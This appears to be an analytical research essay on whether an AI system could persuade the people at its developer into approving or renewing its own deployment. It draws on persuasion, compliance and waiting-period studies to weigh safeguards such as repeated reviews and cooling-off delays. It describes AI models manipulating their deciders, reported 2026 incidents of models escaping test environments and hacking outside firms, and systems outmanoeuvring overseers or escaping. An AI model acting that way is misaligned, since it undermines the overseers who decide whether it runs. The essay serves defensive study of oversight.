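Both formulas assume that the result of one request or review carries no information about the next. This is almost certainly false when the same decider handles each one.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 5% of deciders would always say yes to a certain appeal and the rest never would. Making the appeal fourteen times to one decider then has a 5% chance of success, rather than the 51% it would have if each attempt had an independent 5% chance. Making it once to each of fourteen unconnected deciders, for example at fourteen companies, does have a 51% chance. Likewise, if 80% of deciders would always renew an approval and the rest never would, the chance of passing five reviews by the same decider is 80%, rather than 33%. When decisions tend to go the same way, having many reviews gives less protection, and repeated requests are less dangerous.

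Political scientists had this argument long ago about government programmes. Pressman and Wildavsky's model multiplied the probabilities of all the approvals that an American federal programme needs, and the product was so small that any programme's success seemed surprising. Alexander (1989) concluded in *Improbable Implementation* that the result depended on the model's assumptions and computations, and that the probabilities had no empirical basis. The 80% and 5% used here also have no empirical basis. They illustrate how the two rules differ and are not forecasts.

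Fading makes the results of successive reviews depend on one another. If the decider who is 5 points short reviews the deployment straight after a single conversation, one month later and ten months later, the chances of a yes are 70%, 50% and 8%, according to the table. If everyone's shift shrinks at the same rate, anyone who still approves after ten months must also have approved at the two earlier reviews. The chance of passing all three is therefore 8%, not the roughly 3% that comes from multiplying the chances together. The earlier reviews don't lower the chance that the deployment survives to the end, but they do stop it sooner if it won't pass them all, which may matter a great deal.

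This changes if the AI can talk with the decider again before each review. In the simplest version, each conversation restores the full 12.9 points, so the average decider who is 5 or 10 points short approves every time, and fading offers no protection however many reviews there are. If the effects add up, 5.0 points would remain from the first conversation after a month, and a second conversation would then raise the total to 17.9. That would be enough to win over the average decider who was 15 points short, whom a single conversation could not have persuaded.

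It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research, and note that the AI's advantage months later may depend on how often people talk with it. The review of earlier work in *Talk2AI* suggests that repeated conversations affect, to varying degrees, how certain people are and how they regard the AI. A second conversation might also persuade less than the first, because the AI has already used its easiest arguments or the listener has grown suspicious. But fading influence protects an approval that comes up for renewal only if the AI is absent or much less persuasive the second time, and it will seldom be absent if its developer's staff use it every day.

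### How long the harm takes

A renewable approval is safer than a one-time decision only if a review happens before the harm is complete. If a deployed system could do the damage in two weeks and the next review is in three months, the approval is no safer than a permanent one. If the damage needs fourteen months of continued access, the system has to pass four quarterly reviews as well as the original decision. If each of these five approvals is 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of getting all five is 33%, as calculated above.

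In the threshold model, suppose an average decider who is 5 points short of the threshold approves because of one conversation, and nobody talks to the decider again. By the first quarterly review, only about 2 to 4 points of the effect remain on either of the two curves, so the decider withdraws the approval. The approval has lasted three months, although the conversation kept the decider's support above the threshold for only about one. Weekly reviews by the same person would shorten the approval to five weeks, and daily reviews would shorten it only to about a month, because the decider's support doesn't drop below the threshold until then.

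The review must also be done by someone who can find out what has gone wrong and has the power to stop it. Two sets of incidents from 2026 show how widely the relevant times can differ. In these cases no AI system had persuaded anyone to approve anything, so they are evidence only about timing. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that three OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a repository for AI models, within hours. Harm this fast is done before a board can meet and change its mind, so only automatic limits or someone watching at the time can help.

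Anthropic was slow to notice that its models had broken into outside organisations during security tests that should have been cut off from the internet. The earliest incident was in April. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the affected companies knew about any of the incidents until July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to go through its records. If a review had been scheduled for May or June, reviewers relying on what people at the company then knew would have had no reason to refuse deployment.

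## Can a conversation change what people do without changing what they think?

People often do things without favouring them any more than before, but the threshold model assumes that a conversation wins an approval by raising the decider's support for a deployment. For example, people buy a raffle ticket so that the seller will go away, or sign a petition because a colleague is standing there with a pen. Psychologists call this compliance, which means doing what somebody asks, whether or not one has been persuaded. People can also change their attitude without acting on it, since many who are convinced that a petition is right never get round to signing it.

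If an AI system could obtain an approval through compliance, the speed at which attitudes fade would matter much less, because the approval would not have depended on a changed attitude. The model can accommodate this with one more term. Let D be the number of points by which a conversation lowers the threshold for acting, and q(t) the share of that reduction left after a time t. The decider then approves if

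E × r(t) + D × q(t) ≥ g

where, as before, E is the immediate gain in support, r(t) the share of it that remains, and g the gap before the conversation. A decider who starts 3 points short approves at once if D is 3, even if E is zero. Experiments on attitudes measure E and r(t), and leave D and q(t) unknown.

### Salesmen's tricks

Salespeople knew how to get people to agree to things without convincing them long before psychologists studied it. The best-known technique is the foot-in-the-door, in which someone makes a small request first so that people are more likely to agree to a large one. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported telephoning housewives to ask whether a few men could come into their homes and list all the household products. About 22% of those asked outright agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap some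 days earlier.

Later results have been much weaker. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication that found the effect in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, tend to find small effects, and no later study has matched the size of the original. The effect is also an imperfect example of compliance without attitude change, because the usual explanation is that people who have done the small favour conclude that they are the sort of person who helps. On that explanation, they change their view of themselves rather than of the people asking.

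The low-ball technique has held up better. The requester first gets agreement, then makes the terms worse. For example, a car salesman agrees on a price, then claims that the dealership would lose money on it and needs another $500. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) pooled 19 comparisons from published studies. After a low-ball, 53.7% of people agreed to the full request, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the full terms at the start. That difference corresponds to a correlation of 0.21 between the technique and compliance. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* (2016), which covers 23 studies and 4,733 people, found a correlation of 0.16, or a difference of roughly 16 percentage points instead of 21.

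The technique stops working when the price rises too far. In one study that Burger and Caputo describe, researchers collected donations for the American Cancer Society. When they asked for $2 outright, 26% of people gave it. When they asked for $1.50 and then raised the request to $2, 41% gave the full amount, but when they started at 50 cents and raised it to $2, only 11% did. Perhaps the people who were first asked for 50 cents felt that someone was trying to trick them. The technique works better when people have said yes aloud and when the same person makes both requests, so part of the effect probably comes from not wanting to let somebody down or look unreliable.

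Most of these studies took place in shops, streets and homes, among people who did not know they were in an experiment. This makes the behaviour believable, but it also means few researchers measured what the participants thought. The studies show that compliance can rise by 16 to 21 points without anyone offering a new argument. The idea that opinions stayed the same is a reasonable guess.

Another technique reverses the foot-in-the-door. The requester first asks for something so large that people refuse, then retreats to the real request. Over several dozen experiments, this has made people slightly more likely to say yes, but has had no reliable effect on whether they then do what they agreed to. In ordinary life, people escape many rash promises by not following through. Someone approving the deployment of an AI system would not have that protection, because they only have to say yes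 and other people then do the work.

### Signatures and opinions

Until recently, almost all experiments on persuasion by AI measured only attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour in their two preregistered petition experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026. The experiments produced 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each participant exchanged messages for about seven minutes with a leading model of the time, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The model had instructions to get the participant to sign one of eight real petitions without revealing this aim. The petitions' topics included nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. The control group had a neutral chat and then the same opportunity to sign, so being asked cannot explain the difference between the groups.

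The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, they also raised support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organisation behind it by 0.18. So, on average, the conversations changed both what people did and what they thought. The reason for treating these as separate effects comes from comparing different kinds of conversation.

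In both experiments, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was not detectably different from zero. If signing followed from attitudes, the conversations that shifted attitudes most should also have produced the most signatures. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the correlation was 0.05 across the first experiment's 15 combinations of five models and three types of instruction, and 0.18 across the second experiment's eight persuasion strategies.

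These correlations are limited evidence because they compare kinds of conversation, not people, and there were few kinds to compare. An individual who signed may well have done so because the conversation had changed their mind. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 data points is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.55, and 0.18 across eight data points with anything from −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which left little variation for attitudes to explain.

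The results for factual arguments are more convincing. Earlier research had found that filling a conversation with facts was the most effective way to shift political opinions, and Hackenburg and colleagues found the same here. In the first experiment, models told to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models given other persuasive instructions. But signing rose by about the same amount, 12 points with the factual instructions and 13 with the others. In the second experiment, the factual strategy was among the best of the eight at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points compared with about 20 for the others. Attitudes also shifted most in the kinds of conversation from which participants said they had learned most (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but reported learning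 showed no such relationship with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

Salespeople would recognize several of the more successful strategies. In one, the model helped participants plan when, where and how to sign, which raised signing by 21.2 points. In another, it led them from shared values to a stated intention and then to an explicit pledge, much as the foot-in-the-door technique moves from a small request to a large one. This raised signing by 20.6 points. Signing rose most, by 23.7 points, when the model was free to combine all the strategies.

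Some of the eight strategies produced no significant change in support for the petition, and the smallest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. Yet all eight raised signing by at least 16 points. This is the experiments' most direct evidence that a conversation can change what people do without changing what they think, at least on average. But a seven-point scale can miss small changes in support, and an average near zero could hide increases among some people and decreases among others.

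Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, found a similar separation on a smaller scale. They assigned 576 Americans to talk about the environment with a spoken AI avatar or a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. All four led people to choose greener products more often in an online shopping task, but only the whale significantly improved environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. This adds only a little support, because nobody bought anything and a significant effect for the whale but not the others doesn't establish that the whale did better than all of them.

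### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

People who already support something may need only a push to act, whereas opponents have to change their minds first. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who supported their petition before the conversation (a rating above 5 on the seven-point scale). The increase in signing came mainly from these supporters, while attitudes shifted mainly among everyone else.

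The researchers compare this with political scientists' distinction between persuading voters and mobilising them. A campaign can win votes by converting opponents or by getting sympathisers to vote, and a method that works for one may be useless for the other. The researchers also checked whether supporters' attitudes failed to rise only because they were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the overall effect on signing.

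This would explain why the two effects were so weakly related. Facts persuade people who were unconvinced, but those people still don't sign. A plan for when and where to sign gets signatures from people who already agreed with the petition. In the threshold model, facts raise E for people far from the threshold, and mobilisation raises D for people close to it.

### A pound for Save the Children

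The closest measured equivalent of a one-time decision is a donation of at most £1. In the fourth experiment of their study comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a typed conversation, which usually lasted about ten minutes. Some participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Others talked with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, and a control group had a neutral chat.

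People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0). With the canvassers, the increase was 6.6 points. The bonus was £1, so each point was worth a penny.

Only some of the AI's lead over the professional canvassers came from persuading more people to give. The share of people who donated anything was 6.0 points higher with the AI, and the average gift among those who donated was 12.9 points larger. Approving a deployment is a yes-or-no decision, so the share who donated anything is the better comparison, and by that measure the AI's lead was modest.

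About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 and the same choice. They detected no effect of the earlier conversation, whether with the AI or a canvasser.

The experiment was too imprecise to show that a push to act fades faster than an opinion. The margin of error around the AI's original effect was nearly 5 points either way, and a follow-up with no more people could hardly have been more precise. If 14% of the effect on donations had remained, as with the AI's effect on policy opinions, it would have been about 3 points, too small to detect reliably. The comparison between the AI and the canvassers is a little more informative. The AI's lead fell from 14.7 points to 1.4, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so probably no more than about a third of it survived.

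The AI talked with 1,528 people, who gave an average of 21.3p more than they otherwise would have, or about £325 altogether. By September they were not detectably more inclined than anyone else to give again, but their first donations still stood. In that respect the donation was a one-time decision. A monthly gift that each donor had to confirm would have been more like a renewable approval, but nobody has tested that version. Hackenburg and colleagues mention recurring donations as a higher-stakes outcome for which persuasion might work differently.

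The follow-up didn't show whether the donors regretted their gifts, because it offered them a new pound rather than the chance to take back the old one. A shopping experiment comes closer to measuring regret. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When an AI had instructions to promote them, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of those people reported noticing any bias.

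Participants could then keep the book or exchange it for a dollar. After they had decided, the researchers explained what had happened, named the sponsored books and let them decide again. Among people whom the AI had tried to persuade, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 points. Salvi and colleagues argue that this was more than superficial compliance, since the people whom the AI had steered valued their books as much as anyone else did. That is a fair argument, and a useful warning against assuming that people will disown a choice they were influenced to make. But most participants in every group had initially preferred the dollar, so few were strongly attached to their books. Only about a third had kept them, so a fall of 5 points is roughly one in seven of those who had kept their books. Participants also made the second decision in the same session as the first, which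 left no time for any persuasion to fade, and some may have stuck with a book because they had already picked it.

### From a petition to an approval

Participants in these experiments had to give up little. To sign a petition, they gave a name and an email address and got some unwanted emails, and they made donations from money they had only just received. The low-ball studies suggest that it becomes much harder to get people to act as a request becomes more demanding, and parts of the first petition experiment suggest the same. Participants who had talked with the AI were 11.3 points more likely to leave the money they had raised with the organisation behind the petition instead of sending it to another charity, which cost them nothing. But they gave only 8p more than the control group from their own bonuses, which ranged from 50p to £4. In a tedious task where they could raise money by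 clicking up to 100 times, they clicked only 2.3 more times, and this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

Cost may not be the whole explanation. The AI in that experiment was trying to get a signature, not a donation. When an AI asked people directly for money for Save the Children, they gave much more. A system seeking approval would presumably ask for it directly.

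A bigger difference is responsibility. No participant had to answer to anyone for signing, and one more name on a petition changes very little. A director who approves the release of a dangerous system may be risking other people's lives, and the approval will be on record. Fear of blame ought to make the director more careful than the participants were. Fear of blame could also have the opposite effect once the director has made a promise. The low-ball technique is most effective after people have agreed in public, and announcing a release date to customers is a public agreement. If somebody then reports that one safety test will not finish in time, going ahead has become slightly riskier, but people in the low-ball studies tended to go ahead even after the terms got slightly worse. No study has tested this on AI releases.

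Effects on behaviour also vary from one setting to another. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. After a conversation with the model Gemini 3 Pro, participants received two requests to act on their final opinion, one for a commitment in principle and one involving money. The control group read one-sided information cards, so the comparison measures what the conversation added to one-sided reading. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and between countries. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test manipulation in the settings where it could do harm. Nobody seems to have tested it in one such setting, the approval of an AI system. Since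 results don't carry over reliably from health to finance, we shouldn't expect results about mother pigs to carry over to decisions about a frontier model.

Two apparent weaknesses of the experiments are less serious here. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their participants were paid for their attention, and that campaigns may struggle to hold anyone's attention for seven minutes outside a survey. But deciders at an AI company are paid for their attention too. The petition-signers also did not know the AI's goal, whereas a decider would at least suspect that a system might favour its own release. That suspicion may protect deciders less than one might hope. In the book experiment, when participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products were labelled, 55.5% still chose one, down from 61.2%, a fall that was not statistically significant.

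The most worrying finding for deployment is that the increase in signing came mainly from existing supporters. Many people who run AI companies will already want to release their systems. If they resemble the petition's supporters, a conversation could lead them to act without changing their opinion of the system. We would then learn nothing about the risk by measuring how quickly opinions revert, since these people would favour release both before the conversation and a year later.

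However, the comparison is imperfect because someone who favours a release but hasn't approved it usually has a reason to wait, such as an unfinished test or an objection from the safety team. Someone who supports a petition but hasn't signed it has probably just not got round to it. The petition experiments show that AI can get willing people to act when only inertia is stopping them, but not that it can get them to override a specific reservation, which may be closer to changing their minds than to mobilising them. If so, the approvals most exposed to mobilisation are the routine ones, such as a request for access that an engineer already considers harmless but has left in a queue.

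Mobilisation can also work against approval. An employee who has private doubts about a release but has said nothing also has an opinion they have not acted on. A colleague who asked them to write the objection down, and agreed with them when and to whom they would send it, would be using the same planning technique that raised petition signing by 21 points.

In both the petition and the donation experiments, people acted right after the conversation. The only later measurement of their behavior came after four and a half months, so nobody knows whether a conversation's effect on behavior would last overnight, let alone through the week before a board meeting.

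## Does a delay before the decision protect the decider?

A company worried about a passing influence on its board can require the directors to wait a week between hearing the case for a release and voting on it. Some of the influence will have faded by then. On the two forgetting curves that fit the AI persuasion experiments, a conversation's effect takes 12 days or three weeks to halve, so more than half of it remains after a week. After one day, the length of Anthropic's review of its model Claude Mythos Preview, 83 to 97% would remain.

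Over a week, sound arguments for a harmless model also lose as much of their persuasive effect as misleading arguments for a dangerous one. To improve decisions and not just make approvals rarer, the deciders have to use the wait to think or to check what they heard.

Experiments on hurried judgment suggest that time to think helps. In 1983 the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund reported that people under time pressure relied more on whatever they had learned first. In 2020 Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook had people judge news headlines quickly, with a memory task to distract them, and then judge the same headlines again with as much time as they wanted. The second time, they believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The extra time in such experiments is short, so they give good reason not to vote in a rush but little evidence about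 whether a week is better than an afternoon.

### Waiting for a handgun

The best-studied compulsory delays are waiting periods for handgun purchases in the United States. Some states make buyers wait, typically two to seven days, between starting the purchase and collecting the gun. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin argue in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (2017) that anger and suicidal impulses tend to pass, so a buyer may no longer want to hurt anyone by the time the gun arrives. The wait might also last longer than a brief opportunity to use the gun, or deter people with a temporary motive from buying one.

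Forty-four states, counting the District of Columbia, had a waiting period for gun purchases at some point between 1970 and 2014. Luca and colleagues compared changes in gun deaths in states that changed their laws with changes elsewhere over the same years, controlling for background checks, poverty, alcohol consumption and other differences. Waiting periods were associated with 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state. Other homicides didn't change significantly, so there is no sign that would-be killers switched weapons. Gun suicides were 7 to 11% lower, but that result did not persist when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend.

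A state that chooses to adopt a waiting period may be changing in other ways too, so the researchers also looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states from February 1994 to November 1998. They again found gun homicides to be 17% lower. The act also required background checks, so this estimate depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the checks from that of the wait.

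Later results are much less encouraging. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates that waiting periods reduce firearm deaths by 5% and firearm homicides by 1% in the long run, but both intervals include zero. The interval for homicides runs from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, so it excludes the earlier estimate of a 17% fall. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* summarises the research as showing that waiting periods may reduce suicides, with only limited evidence for homicides, which is almost the opposite of what Luca and colleagues concluded. So it remains unclear how many suicides and how many homicides these laws prevent.

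Even the 17% would be only weak evidence about boards. Rage can pass in an evening, but more than half of a change in opinion probably survives a week. People can also keep trying to persuade a board during the delay, while nobody works to keep a gun buyer angry during the wait.

### Cancelling afterwards

Many consumer laws put the delay after the decision. Since the 1970s, a federal rule in the United States has given people three business days to cancel most purchases from door-to-door sellers. Lawmakers expected buyers to change their minds once the effect of the sales talk faded. If they were right, buyers should cancel fairly often.

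Buyers seldom cancel a purchase during a cooling-off period. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014), research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and found 155 that gave customers written notice of a right to cancel and would answer questions. Of these, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Sovern also describes two surveys from 1981. In one, researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers and found nobody who had cancelled a purchase under the three-day rule. In the other, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that buyers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

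Perhaps most buyers were happy. In the 1981 consumer survey, 78% were very satisfied with their purchase. The businesses that agreed to talk to Sovern's assistants may also have been the more honest ones, whose customers had less to regret. But of the 28 people in the consumer survey who were less than very satisfied, 87% did nothing about it. Some said it was too much trouble, or that they didn't want to offend the salesperson.

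Sovern's other explanations would also apply to a board. People become attached to what they have. In one experiment, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about nine in ten of each group refused to swap. People also forget, or never learn, that they can cancel. Among sellers who gave only written notice of the right to cancel, 53% reported that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned it aloud.

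A problem may also appear too late for the buyer to cancel. In 1981 about four-fifths of buyers received their goods only after the three days had run out. Sovern told a Philadelphia Inquirer columnist in *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014) that the right does very little good if the company can keep buyers from discovering a problem before it expires. A dangerous AI system that behaved well throughout its trial period would defeat a right to cancel in the same way.

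The threshold model can show the difference between the two kinds of delay. Once a board has approved a system, doing nothing keeps it running. Suppose that reversing the approval takes an extra s points of doubt, to overcome embarrassment and the work already done. The decider then withdraws only if

E × r(t) < g − s

The decider who starts 10 points short and has 5.0 points of influence left after a month refuses if the vote comes after that month. If the vote comes on the first day with a month to cancel, the decider withdraws the approval only if s is below 5. Fading that is enough to prevent an approval may therefore not be enough to reverse one.

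The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues fits this, since few people who had kept a book gave it up when they learned that an AI had steered them. The share keeping a book fell by almost the same amount whether people had seen both warnings and "Sponsored" labels from the start or neither.

In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose the terms of certain loans three days before a borrower pledged a home as security. House and Senate negotiators changed this to a right to cancel for three days after signing, and did not explain why in their report.

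Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, argues for putting the delay before the commitment. A contract signed at the door would lapse unless the buyer contacted the company 24 to 48 hours later to confirm it. In an online survey, Harrison and a colleague, Josh Newton, presented 759 people with versions of this arrangement and of a right to cancel. People with a right to cancel stuck with their choice even when the alternative was better. An online survey doesn't reproduce the pressure of a salesman in the home, but some experience with real contracts also supports putting the delay first. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* notes that buyers of retirement homes and building work rarely cancel after signing, because those likely to withdraw have already done so during the long negotiations.

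A company could copy Harrison's rule by making its approvals lapse unless the board confirms them after a waiting period. A director who had lost interest or forgotten would then stop the release by doing nothing.

### A wait with the persuader in the room

Harrison adds that the confirmation rule would work best if the seller couldn't contact the buyer during the delay. A delay doesn't protect the buyer if the seller can use it to keep persuading them. About 30% of the people in the survey responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to go ahead.

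A known voting date makes this worse, because the persuader can save the strongest attempt until just before the vote. Suppose a company votes 30 days after each application for release. If a director last spoke with the AI 30 days before the vote, about 39% of the influence remains. If they spoke the evening before, at least 83% remains, and the delay has given almost no protection. Protection therefore depends on the time since the last contact, not since the application. Restarting the 30 days after every contact would let anyone postpone the vote indefinitely, so it would be simpler to keep directors away from the system, and from briefings it has written, for the last two or three weeks before the vote.

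The safety team's warnings presumably fade during the delay too, so the company has to decide whether the team should also keep quiet. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* starts from the finding that a message preparing people to resist misinformation still works after a week, though some researchers expect it to weaken from about the second week. The study tested whether repeating the message would restore the protection. Letting the safety team repeat its case while the AI is silent would tilt the vote towards refusal. A company might reasonably want that if it can reverse a refusal next month but can't reverse a release.

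Rules about contact don't help with a director who has already decided. Sovern cites research in which people who had predicted the winner of a horse race then rated that horse more highly. A director who privately promises the chief executive a yes on the first Monday is much like a buyer who has signed a contract, because the wait now offers only a chance to cancel, which people are reluctant to do. Asking directors not to state a view until the wait is over might help, but nobody can check what they tell each other in private.

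### When waiting makes influence stronger

A delay can also make matters worse by giving a message more influence. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues found that an army propaganda film had a larger effect on American soldiers' opinions nine weeks after they saw it than after five days. They later proposed that people at first reject a message because they distrust its source, then remember the message without connecting it to the source. Psychologists call this delayed increase the sleeper effect.

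Something similar could happen to a board. An AI system makes a good case for its release, and a safety researcher then reports that it has misled its testers. The report cancels the argument. But if the directors forget the report sooner than the argument, their support for release rises while they wait. If the report takes away C points, and a share w(t) of that reduction remains after a time t, the influence left is

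E × r(t) − C × w(t)

If E and C are both 12.9 points, they cancel on the first day. If 39% of the argument's effect remains after a month but only 10% of the report's, the net effect is 5.0 − 1.3 = 3.7 points in favour of release. A director who started 3 points short of approving would refuse on the first day but approve a month later. The 10% figure is invented, and if both effects faded at the same rate, they would still cancel and the director would still refuse.

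Researchers long disputed whether people forget in this lopsided way. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) called the sleeper effect notoriously hard to obtain or replicate. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) later pooled 72 sets of results. Among people given a reason to distrust the message, agreement rose over time by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. It rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so on average there was no true sleeper effect. Persuasion by trusted sources fell by about 0.2 standard deviations.

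The effect did appear under particular conditions. Agreement rose by about 0.25 standard deviations when the reason for distrust came after the arguments, and when people were able and motivated to think about the arguments because they had heard the message more than once, knew the subject or had a stake in it. The arguments also had to be strong, and the reason for distrust had to be strong enough to cancel most of their effect at first. When people were persuaded despite the reason for distrust, the persuasion faded as usual.

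These conditions fit a board closely. Directors know the subject, have a great deal at stake and hear the case for release many times. The order of events may fit too, since staff can use a model for weeks before an evaluator finds something wrong with it. However, 88% of the samples consisted of university students, the typical group had 27 people, and most of the topics mattered little to the participants. The increase of 0.25 is also modest. A shorter wait isn't an obvious remedy, because the length of the delay, which averaged 18 days, made no difference to the effect.

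Reminding people of the reason for distrust is more promising. In the 11 sets of results that recorded whether people remembered that reason, the sleeper effect was larger when fewer did. In an experiment from 1953, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations when the researchers reminded people of the untrustworthy source just before the second measurement, and rose by 0.11 when they didn't. Either change could be due to chance. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on false news stories, found that the warnings helped only briefly. A board that waits should therefore reread the safety report on the day it votes.

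Warning people first may work better still. Kumkale and Albarracín found no sleeper effect on average when the reason for distrust came before the arguments. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved people by 12.6 points out of 100 without a warning and by 13.1 with a label identifying it as an AI, which nearly all of them already knew. The shift was 6.3 points when a card shown beforehand also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its purpose.

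In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface that pointed out an AI's manipulation during the conversation also reduced the AI's effect on beliefs. After the researchers told everyone about the AI's real incentive, people who had seen the warnings still trusted its advice less than people who were learning of the incentive for the first time. It would be useful to know whether early warnings still work a month later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, and they suspect people may get used to such warnings.

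### What waiting costs

A pause of two or three weeks before a release is short compared with the time it takes to develop a model, but people who would have benefited from the model have to do without it in the meantime, and a rival may get there first. If only careful developers wait, a careless one may be the first to release a system of that kind. A rule that bound every developer would remove that disadvantage, though somebody would have to enforce it across borders.

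A less familiar objection is that delaying a release may not prevent the more dangerous use of a system. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal deployment. Its author expects the most important AI systems to do AI research inside the company, where each one helps to build its successor and could pass on any bad aims. By the time the company considered releasing a successor capable of taking over, the decision would come too late. That system might appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back, or escape. Competition would also push the company towards releasing it.

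Meanwhile, the delay would widen the gap between the systems the company has and those everyone else knows about. Outside researchers could not study the newest model, governments would understand less about what was coming, and a few people would have the most powerful systems to themselves. The author's example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public four months later. The author thinks that it posed little risk of global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training.

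The author is tentative and takes the objections seriously. Holding a model back probably does reduce misuse for a while, for example by people planning cyberattacks. Public release also lets rivals use the model for their own AI research or train on its answers, which the author thinks may be the biggest drawback of release. A delayed release might also be a first step towards slowing internal use.

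The argument is strongest for systems that can do most AI research themselves and for delays of months, but weaker against a short pause before a vote. A company can keep using a model internally after releasing it, so the pause doesn't create the internal danger. A three-week pause also adds little to the gap in public knowledge unless progress is extremely fast.

But internal use is a serious problem for a delay meant to let the model's influence fade, because people who keep using the model can still be influenced by it. For the delay to work, at least the people who will vote would have to stop using it, and the company would lose some of the model's help.

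The wait could instead come before internal use begins. The author suggests that companies should release models that are close to automating AI research before using them for that research. A company that disliked this idea could still pause between the end of training and when its staff get access. Only the testers would have talked with the system by then, so there would be much less influence to wait out.

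## Are decisions to deploy frontier models made once or revisited?

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, usually gets several approvals. The developer first lets its own staff use the model, often during training. It may then give access to a few outside partners before releasing the model to the public. Later it may update the model, limit what it will do, suspend it, and eventually retire it. Decision-makers whose enthusiasm for the model has faded could stop it at any of these points, if someone asks them to decide again.

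### Who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, the final decision on whether the company has assessed catastrophic risk well enough and on what follows for development and deployment. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems would create much of the danger anyway.

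Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks makes every final decision. That person can overrule the group or decide without it, since the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, but only if it learns of it.

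In the LaMDA episode at Google, an engineer was persuaded but the engineer's supervisor was not. A chief executive who is persuaded has no day-to-day supervisor to disagree. At both companies a safety specialist can object to a release, and at Anthropic one shares the decision, but neither company normally needs its board's consent.

These procedures also do little to address persuasion. OpenAI used to track it as one of the dangerous abilities that could hold up a release. The company removed persuasion from the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework because it judged that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It now handles persuasion mainly through rules on how people may use its products. Those rules are aimed at uses such as political campaigning, and would do little to protect OpenAI's own staff from being persuaded by a model.

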